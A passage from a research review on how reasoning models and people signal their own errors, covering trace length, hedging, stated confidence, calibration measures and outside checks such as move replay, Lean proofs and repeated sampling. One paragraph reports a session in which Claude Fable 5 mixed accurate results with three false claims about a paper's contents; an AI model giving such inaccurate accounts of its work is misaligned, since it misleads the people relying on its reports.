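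A larger problem is that the setting hardly changed trace length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other tasks. Hu and Wang acknowledge that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. Even a setting that doubled every trace would not change the correlation, because they measured length on a logarithmic scale. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the match reflects real computation.

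Their arithmetic results are more useful. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the harder kind of sum, such as one with an extra number or a carried digit. This doesn't quite contradict the finding on one- and two-digit sums, since a difference can be consistent in direction but small. But it does make it less likely that trace length only reflects a habit of wordiness.

Someone who wants a warning of errors can leave much of this dispute unresolved. A long trace can be a useful signal even if many of its tokens don't contribute to the answer, as long as length keeps rising with difficulty. They most need to know whether length also distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

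### Slower on hard problems, or longer on failed attempts

Spending more time on hard problems is different from persisting with a particular attempt. Two solvers could both take longest on the same puzzles even if one abandons hopeless attempts early and the other keeps going. A correlation between their solving times across puzzles would not reveal this difference.

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. The main test used 4,091 human attempts at 400 grid puzzles and the traces of six open reasoning models. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for the five models with enough data.

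Comparing the average time of successes and failures across puzzles would be misleading, because hard puzzles both take longer and fail more often. Suppose ten people try an easy puzzle. Eight solve it in 60 seconds each, and two fail after 45. Ten people also try a hard puzzle. Two solve it in 160 seconds each, and eight fail after 120. On each puzzle, successes take a third longer than failures, but across both puzzles, successes average 80 seconds and failures 105.

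Wang removed this distortion with a regression that gives every puzzle its own baseline:

$$\log t_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \beta_{\mathrm{LRM}}\,(c_i \times \mathrm{LRM}_i) + \delta_{\mathrm{agent}} + \gamma_{\mathrm{item}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the duration of attempt $i$, in seconds for people and tokens for models, and $c_i$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. $\mathrm{LRM}_i$ is 1 for a model (a "large reasoning model") and 0 for a person. The item effect $\gamma_{\mathrm{item}}$ accounts for how long a given puzzle usually takes. The agent effect $\delta_{\mathrm{agent}}$ accounts for the usual duration for each model and for people as a group, so a wordy model doesn't distort the result. $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining random variation.

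The slope $\beta$ is the difference in log duration between people's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle, and the corresponding slope for models is $\beta + \beta_{\mathrm{LRM}}$. The interaction term $\beta_{\mathrm{LRM}}$ measures how far models depart from the human pattern, and it would be zero if success were related to duration in the same way for both. Because durations are on a log scale, the slopes express ratios instead of amounts, which makes seconds and tokens comparable.

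On the grid puzzles the interaction was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since $e^{-0.66}$ is about 0.52, the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people. Wang also fitted people and models separately, which shows the direction of each slope:

| Task | People: successful attempts compared with failed ones | Models: successful attempts compared with failed ones | Interaction in the joint fit |
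|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | 27% longer (+0.24) | 24% shorter (−0.27) | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (+0.10) | 28% shorter (−0.33) | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer (+0.42) | 36% longer (+0.31) | −0.97 |

*Slopes from Wang's regressions in brackets. The percentages convert them from the logarithmic scale. The human slope for intuitive reasoning is not statistically reliable.*

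On the same grid puzzle, people who succeeded had usually worked longer than those who failed, while models that failed had usually written more than those that succeeded. The result held when Wang changed the statistical method, with estimates from −0.66 to −0.94. It also held for each of the four best-sampled models separately. The pattern was the same but less clear on the intuitive-reasoning task, which asks for physical and social inferences from short stories.

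### Two cautions about the comparison

Each model contributed only one attempt per puzzle, so the model result compares different models on the same puzzle and doesn't show that a given model writes more on the runs it fails. The human data don't identify individual participants, so the regression can't distinguish people who quit early on one puzzle from people who are careless on all of them. The eye-tracking study gives a reason to take this second limitation seriously. If better reasoners both take more time and solve more problems, they would produce part of the human pattern even if nobody gave up.

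The models were also weak at this task, and the four with the most samples failed between 80% and 95% of the grid puzzles they answered. Nobody knows whether the strongest models, which rarely fail, also take longer when they do.

### The relational exception

The relational task is an exception to this pattern. It requires people and models to combine statements about how things relate, much as one would use "Ann is taller than Bea" and "Bea is taller than Cara" to conclude that Ann is taller than Cara. In separate fits, both people and models took longer on successful attempts. In the joint fit, which used the 58 problems common to both, the models' slope fell from +0.31 to −0.50.

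The sign changes because the baseline for each problem changes. The separate fit bases it on the models' own traces, while the joint fit bases it mostly on people's attempts, which make up 13,540 of the 13,888. If a problem is hard for models but quick for people, the models' traces look unusually long for that problem in the joint fit, and the regression attributes the excess to failure. The same effect could inflate the joint estimate on the grid puzzles, though the separate fits there already have opposite signs.

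Each model made only five to eight errors on the relational problems, so either slope could have changed considerably if a few answers had been different. This task therefore neither confirms the grid-puzzle result nor counts heavily against it.

### Why people stop and models continue

Wang explains the difference in terms of what further work is worth. After $t$ units of thinking, a solver is in some state $s_t$ and could stop with an answer worth $V(s_t)$. One more unit is worth

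$$\mathrm{mVOC}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\right] - \kappa$$

The first term is the expected improvement in the answer, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for the extra work. A solver that follows this rule continues while the result is positive. Continuing takes people time and effort, so they may reasonably stop when progress seems unlikely. A model's behavior comes from training. If training rewarded some feature of long responses for its own sake, the model could keep writing well past the point where more work would improve the answer.

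The human records fit this account fairly well. Among failed attempts at the grid puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. Controlling for the number of edits roughly halved the human slope, from 0.24 to 0.13, so about half of the extra time on successful attempts was associated with extra edits. The slope was also steeper on the hardest puzzles than on the easiest, as one would expect if people give up more readily on hard puzzles.

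The account has not been tested on models. The explanation may also be simpler. A solver that stops when it finds a convincing answer will stop early when the search goes well, so its failures will be long even if continuing was sensible each time. Wang proposes an experiment that could separate these explanations by randomly assigning repeated runs of the same problem to different token limits. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, the long failures would be a side effect of a useful habit. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the extra text would be waste.

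### Hedging and repetition

On the grid puzzles, failed traces also contained more hedges, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", than successful traces of the same length. The difference was about 0.43 hedges per thousand characters, or roughly nine in a trace of 20,000 characters. So models also show hesitation, which the popular contrast attributes only to people, but it appears in the trace and not in the answer.

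On the relational problems, failed traces repeated more of their own wording and used a less varied vocabulary than successful ones. Their rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7 percentage points higher. Hedging didn't reliably distinguish failures from successes on these problems, and repetition didn't on the grid puzzles. Explicit self-corrections such as "scratch that" didn't reliably distinguish them on either task. Anyone using these signs would have to check which one works for their task.

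Agents that search for information show the same pattern, but weakly. In *How AI agents search*, correct answers mostly came with shorter traces and fewer repeated queries, but the differences were generally small and some agents didn't show them.

### What a long trace or a quick answer means

Length is a stronger warning of error in these models than in people. In a mixed batch of problems, a trace may be long because the problem is hard or because the attempt is failing. Both make an error more likely, so an observer can use length as a warning without knowing which applies. Wang reports the raw gap between wrong and right attempts in standard deviations of log length. On the grid puzzles, it was between 1.5 and 3.1 for the four best-sampled models and −0.1 for people. If log length follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen failed trace from one of these models is longer than a randomly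 chosen successful one at least 85% of the time. For people the figure is about 47%, slightly below chance. The gap for models was smaller on the other two tasks, between 0.6 and 2.0, but every model showed it.

Warnings based on trace length still miss many errors and raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its failed traces are longer by one standard deviation. A length cutoff that flags 10% of the right answers would flag about 95 right answers and 20 wrong ones. About 17% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. The flags would help in choosing which answers to check first, but they would miss about 30 of the 50 errors.

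Davidson's results suggest that time spent is also a sign of difficulty in judgement calls. On the 20% of post pairs where a model reasoned least, it chose the same post as the human participant 75% to 95% of the time. On the 20% where it reasoned most, agreement fell to between 51% and 63%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These pairs have no correct answer, but they are plausibly the ones that most need a second look.

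A trace is unusually long only in comparison with the same model's traces on similar problems. In Davidson's study, the average trace for the same pairs ranged from about 300 tokens for OpenAI's o3 to 2,100 for Qwen 3.5 9B. An unusually short trace can also be a sign of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, traces shrank as the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that a model is most likely to be right when its trace is of an intermediate length. That length was greater for problems with more steps to keep track of, and discarding answers whose traces were far from it improved accuracy.

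On a hard problem, a person who answers very quickly may have given up or never really tried, while one who takes a long time is somewhat more likely to have succeeded. Response time means almost the opposite for these models, so a manager who learned from colleagues to trust the slowest answer would be badly misled.

### When there is no trace to read

These measures depend on what the provider reveals. If the provider hides the trace but reports how many tokens it contained, researchers can still use the main signal, its length. Davidson could include o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for this reason, although o3's counts came only in blocks of 64. Researchers can't see the wording of a hidden trace, including its hedges and repetitions.

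A summary restores some of the reasoning's content. Gemini's summaries mentioned secondary considerations, such as replies and the number of likes, more often when the two posts contained the same slur, which helps a reader see why the choice was difficult. But a summary may leave out hesitation, and it can't show how often the original reasoning returned to the same points.

If the provider reveals neither the text of the trace nor its token count, the only remaining measure of time spent is the delay in seconds. That delay depends on the speed of the hardware and the effort setting as well as the length of the trace, so a reply may be slow just because the server is busy.

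If a model doesn't reason before answering but has room to write, the length of its response can still give some warning of an error. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace, wrote longer responses to the relational problems it got wrong. On the grid puzzles, its response length was unrelated to human response time, and it solved too few to show whether its wrong responses were longer. When the required output is a single letter or a list of moves, the format or the solution determines the response length, so length no longer helps identify errors.

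The probabilities from which the model draws its tokens may still reflect difficulty. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) found that models favored their preferred answer by a wider probability margin on logic problems that people answered faster. But few users see those probabilities, so in practice most have to rely on the model's stated confidence.

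## Stated confidence as a sign of error

Stated confidence is the easiest sign of error to check, because anyone can ask a model how sure it is. In models from 2025 and 2026, it is usually a weak sign. These models tend to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but the difference is often small, and they still state 80% confidence or more in many wrong answers. People also misjudge their own answers, and researchers have seldom compared people and models on the same questions.

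### Level and separation

Calibration is how closely a solver's stated confidence matches how often it is right, while sensitivity is how reliably it states higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A solver can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a solver gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. If it states 90% confidence in every answer, its confidence is 20 points too high and doesn't help anyone find the 30 errors. If it instead states 80% for every right answer and 60% for every wrong one, the figures still don't match its accuracy, which is 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. But anyone who noticed the pattern could use it to identify every error.

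The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and let $c$ be the confidence of each:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance.

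Two other measures are common, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of answers in the band. The Brier score is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Measure | 90% for every answer | 80% for right answers, 60% for wrong ones |
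|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +20 points | +4 points |
| Expected calibration error | 20 points | 32 points |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.136 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Whether humans or models do better depends on the measure, so even if a model is reported to be "well calibrated", its confidence may not help locate errors.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares two measures of GPT-4.1's confidence in the same 554 answers to a task with images, 296 of which were right. The probabilities the model assigned to its answers averaged 97%, 44 points above its accuracy. The confidence it stated when asked averaged 55%, about one point too high. The two measures separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.644 and 0.648. Dividing the model's scores by a temperature of 16.5 removed the overconfidence from the probabilities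 but did not improve how well they separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.623).

### How well people judge their own answers

People tend to overestimate how well they did on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) takes this pattern from a 2008 paper by the psychologists Moore and Healy, who explain it by imperfect information. Even without any vanity, someone who isn't sure how a quiz went will guess a score closer to a typical one. If a typical score is 6 out of 10, a person who got 9 might guess 8, and a person who got 2 might guess 4.

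That pattern concerns the level of confidence over a whole quiz. The evidence on separation is slightly more favourable to people. On the trick problems discussed earlier, people who gave the tempting wrong answer were less confident than people who solved the problem, and Allwood and Montgomery's participants noticed 45% of their errors in statistics problems.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) also cites research on brain systems that detect conflict, monitor errors and estimate confidence. The best-known error signal is the error-related negativity, a voltage change that scalp electrodes pick up within about a tenth of a second of a wrong response. Experimenters usually record it when people choose rapidly between a few keys and slip despite knowing the right response. The signal probably protects much less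 against a mistake in Reason's sense, because someone who follows a wrong rule has no right response to compare the answer with. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants, for instance, wrote explanations defending their wrong answers.

People's calibration can improve. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models monitor and regulate their own reasoning, cites studies in which training or experience made people's self-assessments more accurate, even in children as young as three.

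### Stated figures, token probabilities and wording

A model's "confidence" can mean a number it states, a probability calculated from its token scores, or how certain its wording sounds. These three often don't match.

A token probability measures how likely the model was to write a particular answer at that point in the text. This makes it hard to use as a sign of error in reasoning models, because once a trace contains the conclusion "the answer is 12", the model is almost certain to give "12" as its final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

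Any model can state a confidence figure, but it generates that figure as text, like the rest of its reply, and the form of the request affects it. One study in the survey by Liu and colleagues found that more than 75% of the figures that leading models gave on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale of 0 to 20 produced more informative answers. Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models stated lower confidence when answering as a layman, although their accuracy hardly changed.

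There is some evidence that stated confidence figures lose information that token probabilities keep. The survey reports M-ratios, which compare how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it could, given the solver's skill. A value of 1 means nothing is lost. Studies using token probabilities found ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05, and studies using stated figures found 0.62 to 0.92. But the first range comes from small open models answering short questions and the second from leading models, so the type of confidence may not be the cause of the difference.

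Most readers can see a model's confidence only in its wording, but several studies in the survey found that phrases such as "it is likely that" mostly don't match the model's own uncertainty, which researchers can estimate from how much its answers vary between runs. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare that paper, presented accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about the paper's design and contents. There was no obvious change of tone to help a reader tell them apart. One session can't show how often this happens.

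### Confidence and difficulty in older models

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. The models showed a weaker form of the human pattern of underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones, but their confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. GPT-4o got 95% of the high-school biology questions right, with a calibration error of 3 points. On expert chemistry it got 35% right, with an error of 49 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 84%.

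GPT-4o's calibration error on expert chemistry fell to 16 points when the experimenters first asked how many of ten questions it could answer, without having it answer them. But this method lowers confidence in general, which can make calibration worse. On college biology, where Llama 3 was right about 90% of the time, its calibration error rose from 1 point to 17.

These three models date from 2024, and none of them is a reasoning model.

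### Newer models on chains of documents

Sánchez's September 2026 study is the most relevant recent test because its questions require chains of two to five look-ups. A typical task is to check whether a fund may enlarge a holding, which means finding the right version of the fund's rules, then the relevant limit, then the fund's current value. Six models each answered the 41 questions three times. In one condition they received only the documents they needed, and in the other they had to find those documents among many irrelevant ones.

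Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. It was right on every two-step question but on only 67% of the five-step ones. Its stated confidence can't have fallen by more than ten points as the number of steps grew, so it gave almost no sign of the increase in errors. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, against an accuracy of 83%. On a separate and much easier quiz about reading charts, it stated 98% and was right 97% of the time, so the same near-certainty looked like excellent calibration.

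The two models below differed most when the evidence was hidden among other documents.

| Stated confidence | Claude Fable 5: right answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 1 of 6 | no answers |
| 60–79% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| 80–89% | 17 of 26 | 1 of 3 |
| 90–100% | 72 of 81 | 96 of 118 |

*Answers with a numerical confidence in Sánchez's harder condition.*

If a reviewer rechecked every answer with a stated confidence below 90%, they would check 37 of Fable 5's answers and catch 14 of its 23 errors in the table. They would check only five of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and catch 4 of its 26 errors. Calculated from these confidence bands alone, AUROC is about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Fable 5's lower confidence figures may reflect the test's search limit, which cut Fable 5 short on 55% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol on 20%.

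Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers with a stated confidence were given at 80% confidence or higher. The true share is probably lower, because the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong for trivial reasons, such as a date in another format. After a provisional regrading, the share fell to about half. High confidence in wrong answers remained common under every scoring method, but the exact rates are uncertain with only 41 questions. The study also predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

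### One person against fifteen models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) compares model confidence directly with human confidence, although it involves only one volunteer. It put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question had four options, so a solver who guessed at random and stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

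Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each scoring 0.103. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer nearly tied for the best Brier score, but that score also rewards accuracy. A solver who is right a share $a$ of the time and always states $a$ as its confidence scores $a(1 - a)$. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 this way, and its actual score was 28% lower. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which gives 0.208, and the actual score was about half that. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence was more informative. Some of the improvement was easy to get, since the unknowable questions obviously deserved about 25% confidence, and another volunteer might have done much worse.

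More reasoning seemed to help in this test. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to about 0.12 at standard and high effort, though better accuracy may explain part of the change. However, in a study included in the survey by Liu and colleagues, long reasoning traces improved performance but made a model's confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. That study used only digit-manipulation tasks, and neither result settles whether more reasoning makes a model's confidence more reliable.

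### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

A model might give low confidence because it has some indication that it is going wrong, or because the question looks like one that models usually get wrong. Moran and Whiting tried to distinguish these two explanations in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026). They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict yes or no whether they could solve a problem before attempting it. The problems came from six tests of general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

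On general-knowledge questions, the models' shared scale of confidence correlated at 0.59 with their shared scale of performance. Moran and Whiting then dropped the items that nearly all the models agreed on, keeping only those where between 10% and 90% of the models said yes and between 10% and 90% succeeded. The correlation fell to 0.23, and on olympiad mathematics it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Some of this drop was inevitable because removing the easiest and hardest items from any test weakens correlations within it.

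Comparing models in pairs avoids that difficulty. If one model says it can solve a problem and another says it can't, the first should be more likely to solve it. For general knowledge, the relation averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Even this weak relation disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy.

Moran and Whiting found from the traces that mathematics only appeared to be an exception, because reasoning models were solving the problem first and then reporting whether they had succeeded. They treat this as a workaround, since they meant to test self-knowledge without an attempt at the problem. Someone who only wants a warning of error need not exclude these reports, because confidence based on an attempt may well be more useful than confidence based on a first impression.

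In another experiment, they asked one model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of yeses as its confidence. They did this for seven combinations of model and test, mostly with older models such as GPT-4o, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. In six of the seven, the average verdict of all the models predicted the model's success better than its own repeated verdicts did.

The confidence a model states before attempting a question therefore works much like a difficulty rating that any model could supply. It can help people decide which questions need a human check, but it is a poor basis for choosing which model should answer a question. Some systems use it for that anyway.

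Moran and Whiting built a simple classifier from features of the question and counts of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" in the text that models wrote while making these judgements. It predicted success better than the model's own verdicts on three of the six tests. On legal questions, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's verdicts.

### Training for better confidence

Overconfidence may come partly from how developers train models. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a problem right, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model then averages 0.2 if it answers and gets 0 if it admits it doesn't know. Moran and Whiting suggest that this kind of reward encourages confident answers.

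A reward based on the Brier score would work differently. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $c$, its expected penalty is

$$p(1 - c)^2 + (1 - p)c^2$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. With a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% costs 0.16 on average and stating 90% costs 0.65.

Training aimed at improving confidence estimates seems to work, at least on familiar kinds of problem. The method in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), which combines written reasoning with features from inside the model, reached an AUROC of 0.878 on mathematics, compared with 0.686 for the stated confidence of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison favours the new method because its developers trained it on one of the three problem sets in the test. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that confidence estimates can be made more reliable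 than those ordinary models state. The survey by Liu and colleagues also reports that rewarding models for judging their own accuracy, as well as for being accurate, brought their wording closer to their actual uncertainty.

### Doubt in the wording of reasoning

Model explanations contain fewer doubts and abandoned ideas than the reasoning of people who think aloud. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026), a small pilot with chess endgames, compared three recordings of people solving problems aloud with four model explanations in each of three styles. One person followed a line of play for several moves and concluded, "This might actually be a draw, so this shouldn't be right." A model explaining a wrong move in the same position described a single plan and called it winning. In another position, a model chose the right move but claimed it would win, although the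 best possible result was a draw.

A larger count also found more hedging in human passages, which averaged 4.3 hedges per 50-word passage, compared with 1.5 for models. It covered 336 human passages and 2,944 model passages. However, the human passages came from only five sources, including two video commentaries, and were all speech, while the model passages were written.

Much of this contrast may arise because the people were thinking while the models were explaining. When the same three people discussed the positions after seeing the solutions, their recordings shrank from an average of 560 words to 210, and words such as "if" and "then" fell from 27 per recording to 7. A model's explanation is more like this later discussion than the search that came before. A reasoning trace is a fairer match for a person thinking aloud, and traces do contain hedges, with more of them in failed attempts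 at the grid puzzles.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a larger scale in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud on 30 problems and 450 traces from 15 open models on the same problems. They then used GPT-4.1 to label each recording and trace for 28 features of reasoning, such as checking a step or commenting on one's own ability.

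Failure was easier to see in the human recordings. Logical coherence, scored from 0 to 2 and adjusted for length, averaged 1.81 in people's correct attempts and 1.02 in their incorrect ones. For the models the difference was only 0.18, so a failed trace read almost as coherently as a successful one. People also spent more of their reasoning on monitoring and steering it when they failed (25%) than when they succeeded (17%). Some said things like "I am not good at this type of problems." The models showed no significant difference in the overall share spent on monitoring and steering, but the share spent on checking steps was 71% lower in incorrect attempts than in correct ones, and the share spent on judging overall progress was 44% lower.

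A lack of checking could itself be a warning sign, although readers are less likely to notice it than an open admission of doubt. On the least clearly defined problems, which asked for a case analysis, people commented on their own limits more often than on well-defined problems, while models did so less often.

These figures warrant caution. The models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters. For problems without a definite answer, an automatic judge compared each response with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a human answer marked "incorrect" may just have been unlike a model's. A single comment about one's limits is also weak evidence of whether an attempt succeeded or failed. In people, the average self-awareness score was 0.88 in failed attempts and 0.82 in successful ones.

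### Do models lack metacognition?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that language models "lack metacognition entirely", which is a stronger position than any drawn from the experiments above. They argue that nothing in a model's design tracks whether its output is reliable, and that a phrase like "I'm not sure" is therefore only more text. They also argue that a model must always produce an answer, whereas people can withhold judgement.

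The last point is the easiest to dispute, because a model that must produce some text can still produce a refusal. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer the sliding puzzles. The claim that expressions of doubt are unconnected to reliability also goes too far. AUROC was about 0.65 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 for Fable 5, and it would be near 0.5 if there were no connection.

A model could learn which questions look hard without monitoring itself. Moran and Whiting's results support this explanation for judgements made before an attempt, but they don't cover confidence given afterwards. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes other evidence that is harder to explain this way. In one set of games, models had to act on what they knew instead of describing it, and they sometimes did so by predicting their own answers. Another study found that GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, was about as good as people at reporting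 how it had weighed the factors in a decision. Researchers have also looked for signs of self-monitoring in models' internal activity.

The survey's evidence on confidence is mixed. In two studies, commercial models' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better than people's did on particular tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, but such experiments often had fewer than 50 examples. However, models on opposite sides of the same debate both expressed high confidence that they would win, and some grew more confident as the debate went on. In one of the football studies, models struggled to revise their confidence after seeing how they had performed, whereas people managed to. Users can't count on a model to become more cautious after several wrong answers, as a colleague often would.

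## Checking the steps and the answer from outside

Since a model's stated confidence is a weak sign of error, people who depend on its answers need checks that don't rely on the model's self-assessment. Programs that replay moves or check formal proofs come closest to certainty, but few everyday tasks are in a form these programs can read. The other checks rely on statistics or judgement, and several of them are weakest at catching errors that a model makes every time.

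| Check | What it needs | What it gives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move replay | Starting position, rules and list of moves | First illegal move and final position | The cause of the error |
| Formal proof check | A proof in a formal language | Acceptance, or the place where the proof fails | A formal statement that differs from the intended claim |
| Repeated sampling | Several runs of the same question | How far the answers agree | Errors that recur on every run |
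| Step grading | A written solution and a second model | A verdict on each step, or the first wrong step | Errors that look plausible or that both models make |
| Trace reading | A visible trace | Bad steps and outside influences that appear in the text | Computation that never reaches the text |
| Internal probe | Access to the model's internal activity, and answers already marked right or wrong | An error score | Some of the errors that recur on every run |

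### Replaying the moves

The program that Cheng and Ling used for sliding puzzles replays each plan and stops at the first illegal move. If every move is legal, it compares the final board with the goal. This requires no judgement, so two people who write such a program separately should get the same results. Cheng and Ling confirmed this with a second program, which replayed all 8,400 plans and reproduced every score.

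A replay program has to check both that every move is legal and that the plan solves the puzzle. On the 80 longest boards, a program that checked only for illegal moves would have passed about 90% of GPT-5.6 Luna's plans, although only 10% of the plans solved the puzzle.

Replay shows where an error occurred but not why. A solver may make an illegal move after losing track of the blank or after misunderstanding the rule, and the list of moves looks the same in both cases. Replay also needs a complete set of rules. A program can test a delivery schedule against driving times and opening hours, but it can't detect that a customer has moved if nobody has entered the new address. Within those limits, replay is the fairest check for comparing people with models because it treats their written moves the same way.

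### Formal proof checking

A similar method works for mathematics if a person or model writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that each inference follows from the axioms, the assumptions and earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. In an ordinary proof, someone might cancel $x - y$ from both sides of an equation and forget that $x$ could equal $y$. In Lean, that step requires a proof that $x - y$ isn't zero, and the program rejects the argument without one.

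In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean checked. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand.

A computer check establishes that the proof supports the formal statement, but experts still have to decide whether that statement expresses the intended claim. A missing condition in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

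Most solutions are in ordinary language, and translating them into Lean takes effort. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests an intermediate method, in which a model rewrites a proof as separate modules and then checks each one. Because a model still does the checking, the method can miss errors that a formal checker would catch.

### Running the question again

When no exact check is available, the simplest alternative is to ask the model the same question several times. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a basic score for disagreement:

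$$u(x) = 1 - \max_y \hat{p}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\hat{p}(y \mid x)$ is the share of runs on question $x$ that end in answer $y$, so the score is 1 minus the share of the most common answer.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 24, and a model gives 24 on seven runs out of ten and 42 on the other three. The disagreement score is 0.3, which gives a reviewer a reason to look more closely, and a majority vote picks the right answer. Now suppose the model gives 42 on all ten runs. The score is 0, the same as if the model had been right every time, so it can't reveal an error that the model makes on every run.

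Too few runs can hide even the first kind of error. If each run has a 30% chance of ending in 42 and otherwise ends in 24, three runs will all agree 37% of the time, and ten runs only about 3%.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors this method misses. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

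For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, a measure of disagreement separated varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. This makes sense because self-consistent errors by definition never vary, while some right answers do. These were short factual questions, but the comparison of pass@k and pass^k suggests the same difficulty on harder tasks, since the strongest models mostly fail the same questions every time.

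Reasoning makes matching errors more likely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so that nothing else about the models differed. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, would match:

$$C(p) = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

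For problem $p$, $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is how many of them were $a$. If a model answers 12 three times and 15 twice, and both are wrong, the result is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4), or 0.4.

The chance of a match rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and two model sizes. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems. Models also make fewer errors with reasoning, so the errors being compared come partly from different problems. But the increase remained in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

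Voting can still be useful for reasoning models. Switching reasoning on also cut the share of problems that the model got right less than half the time, by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain majority vote.

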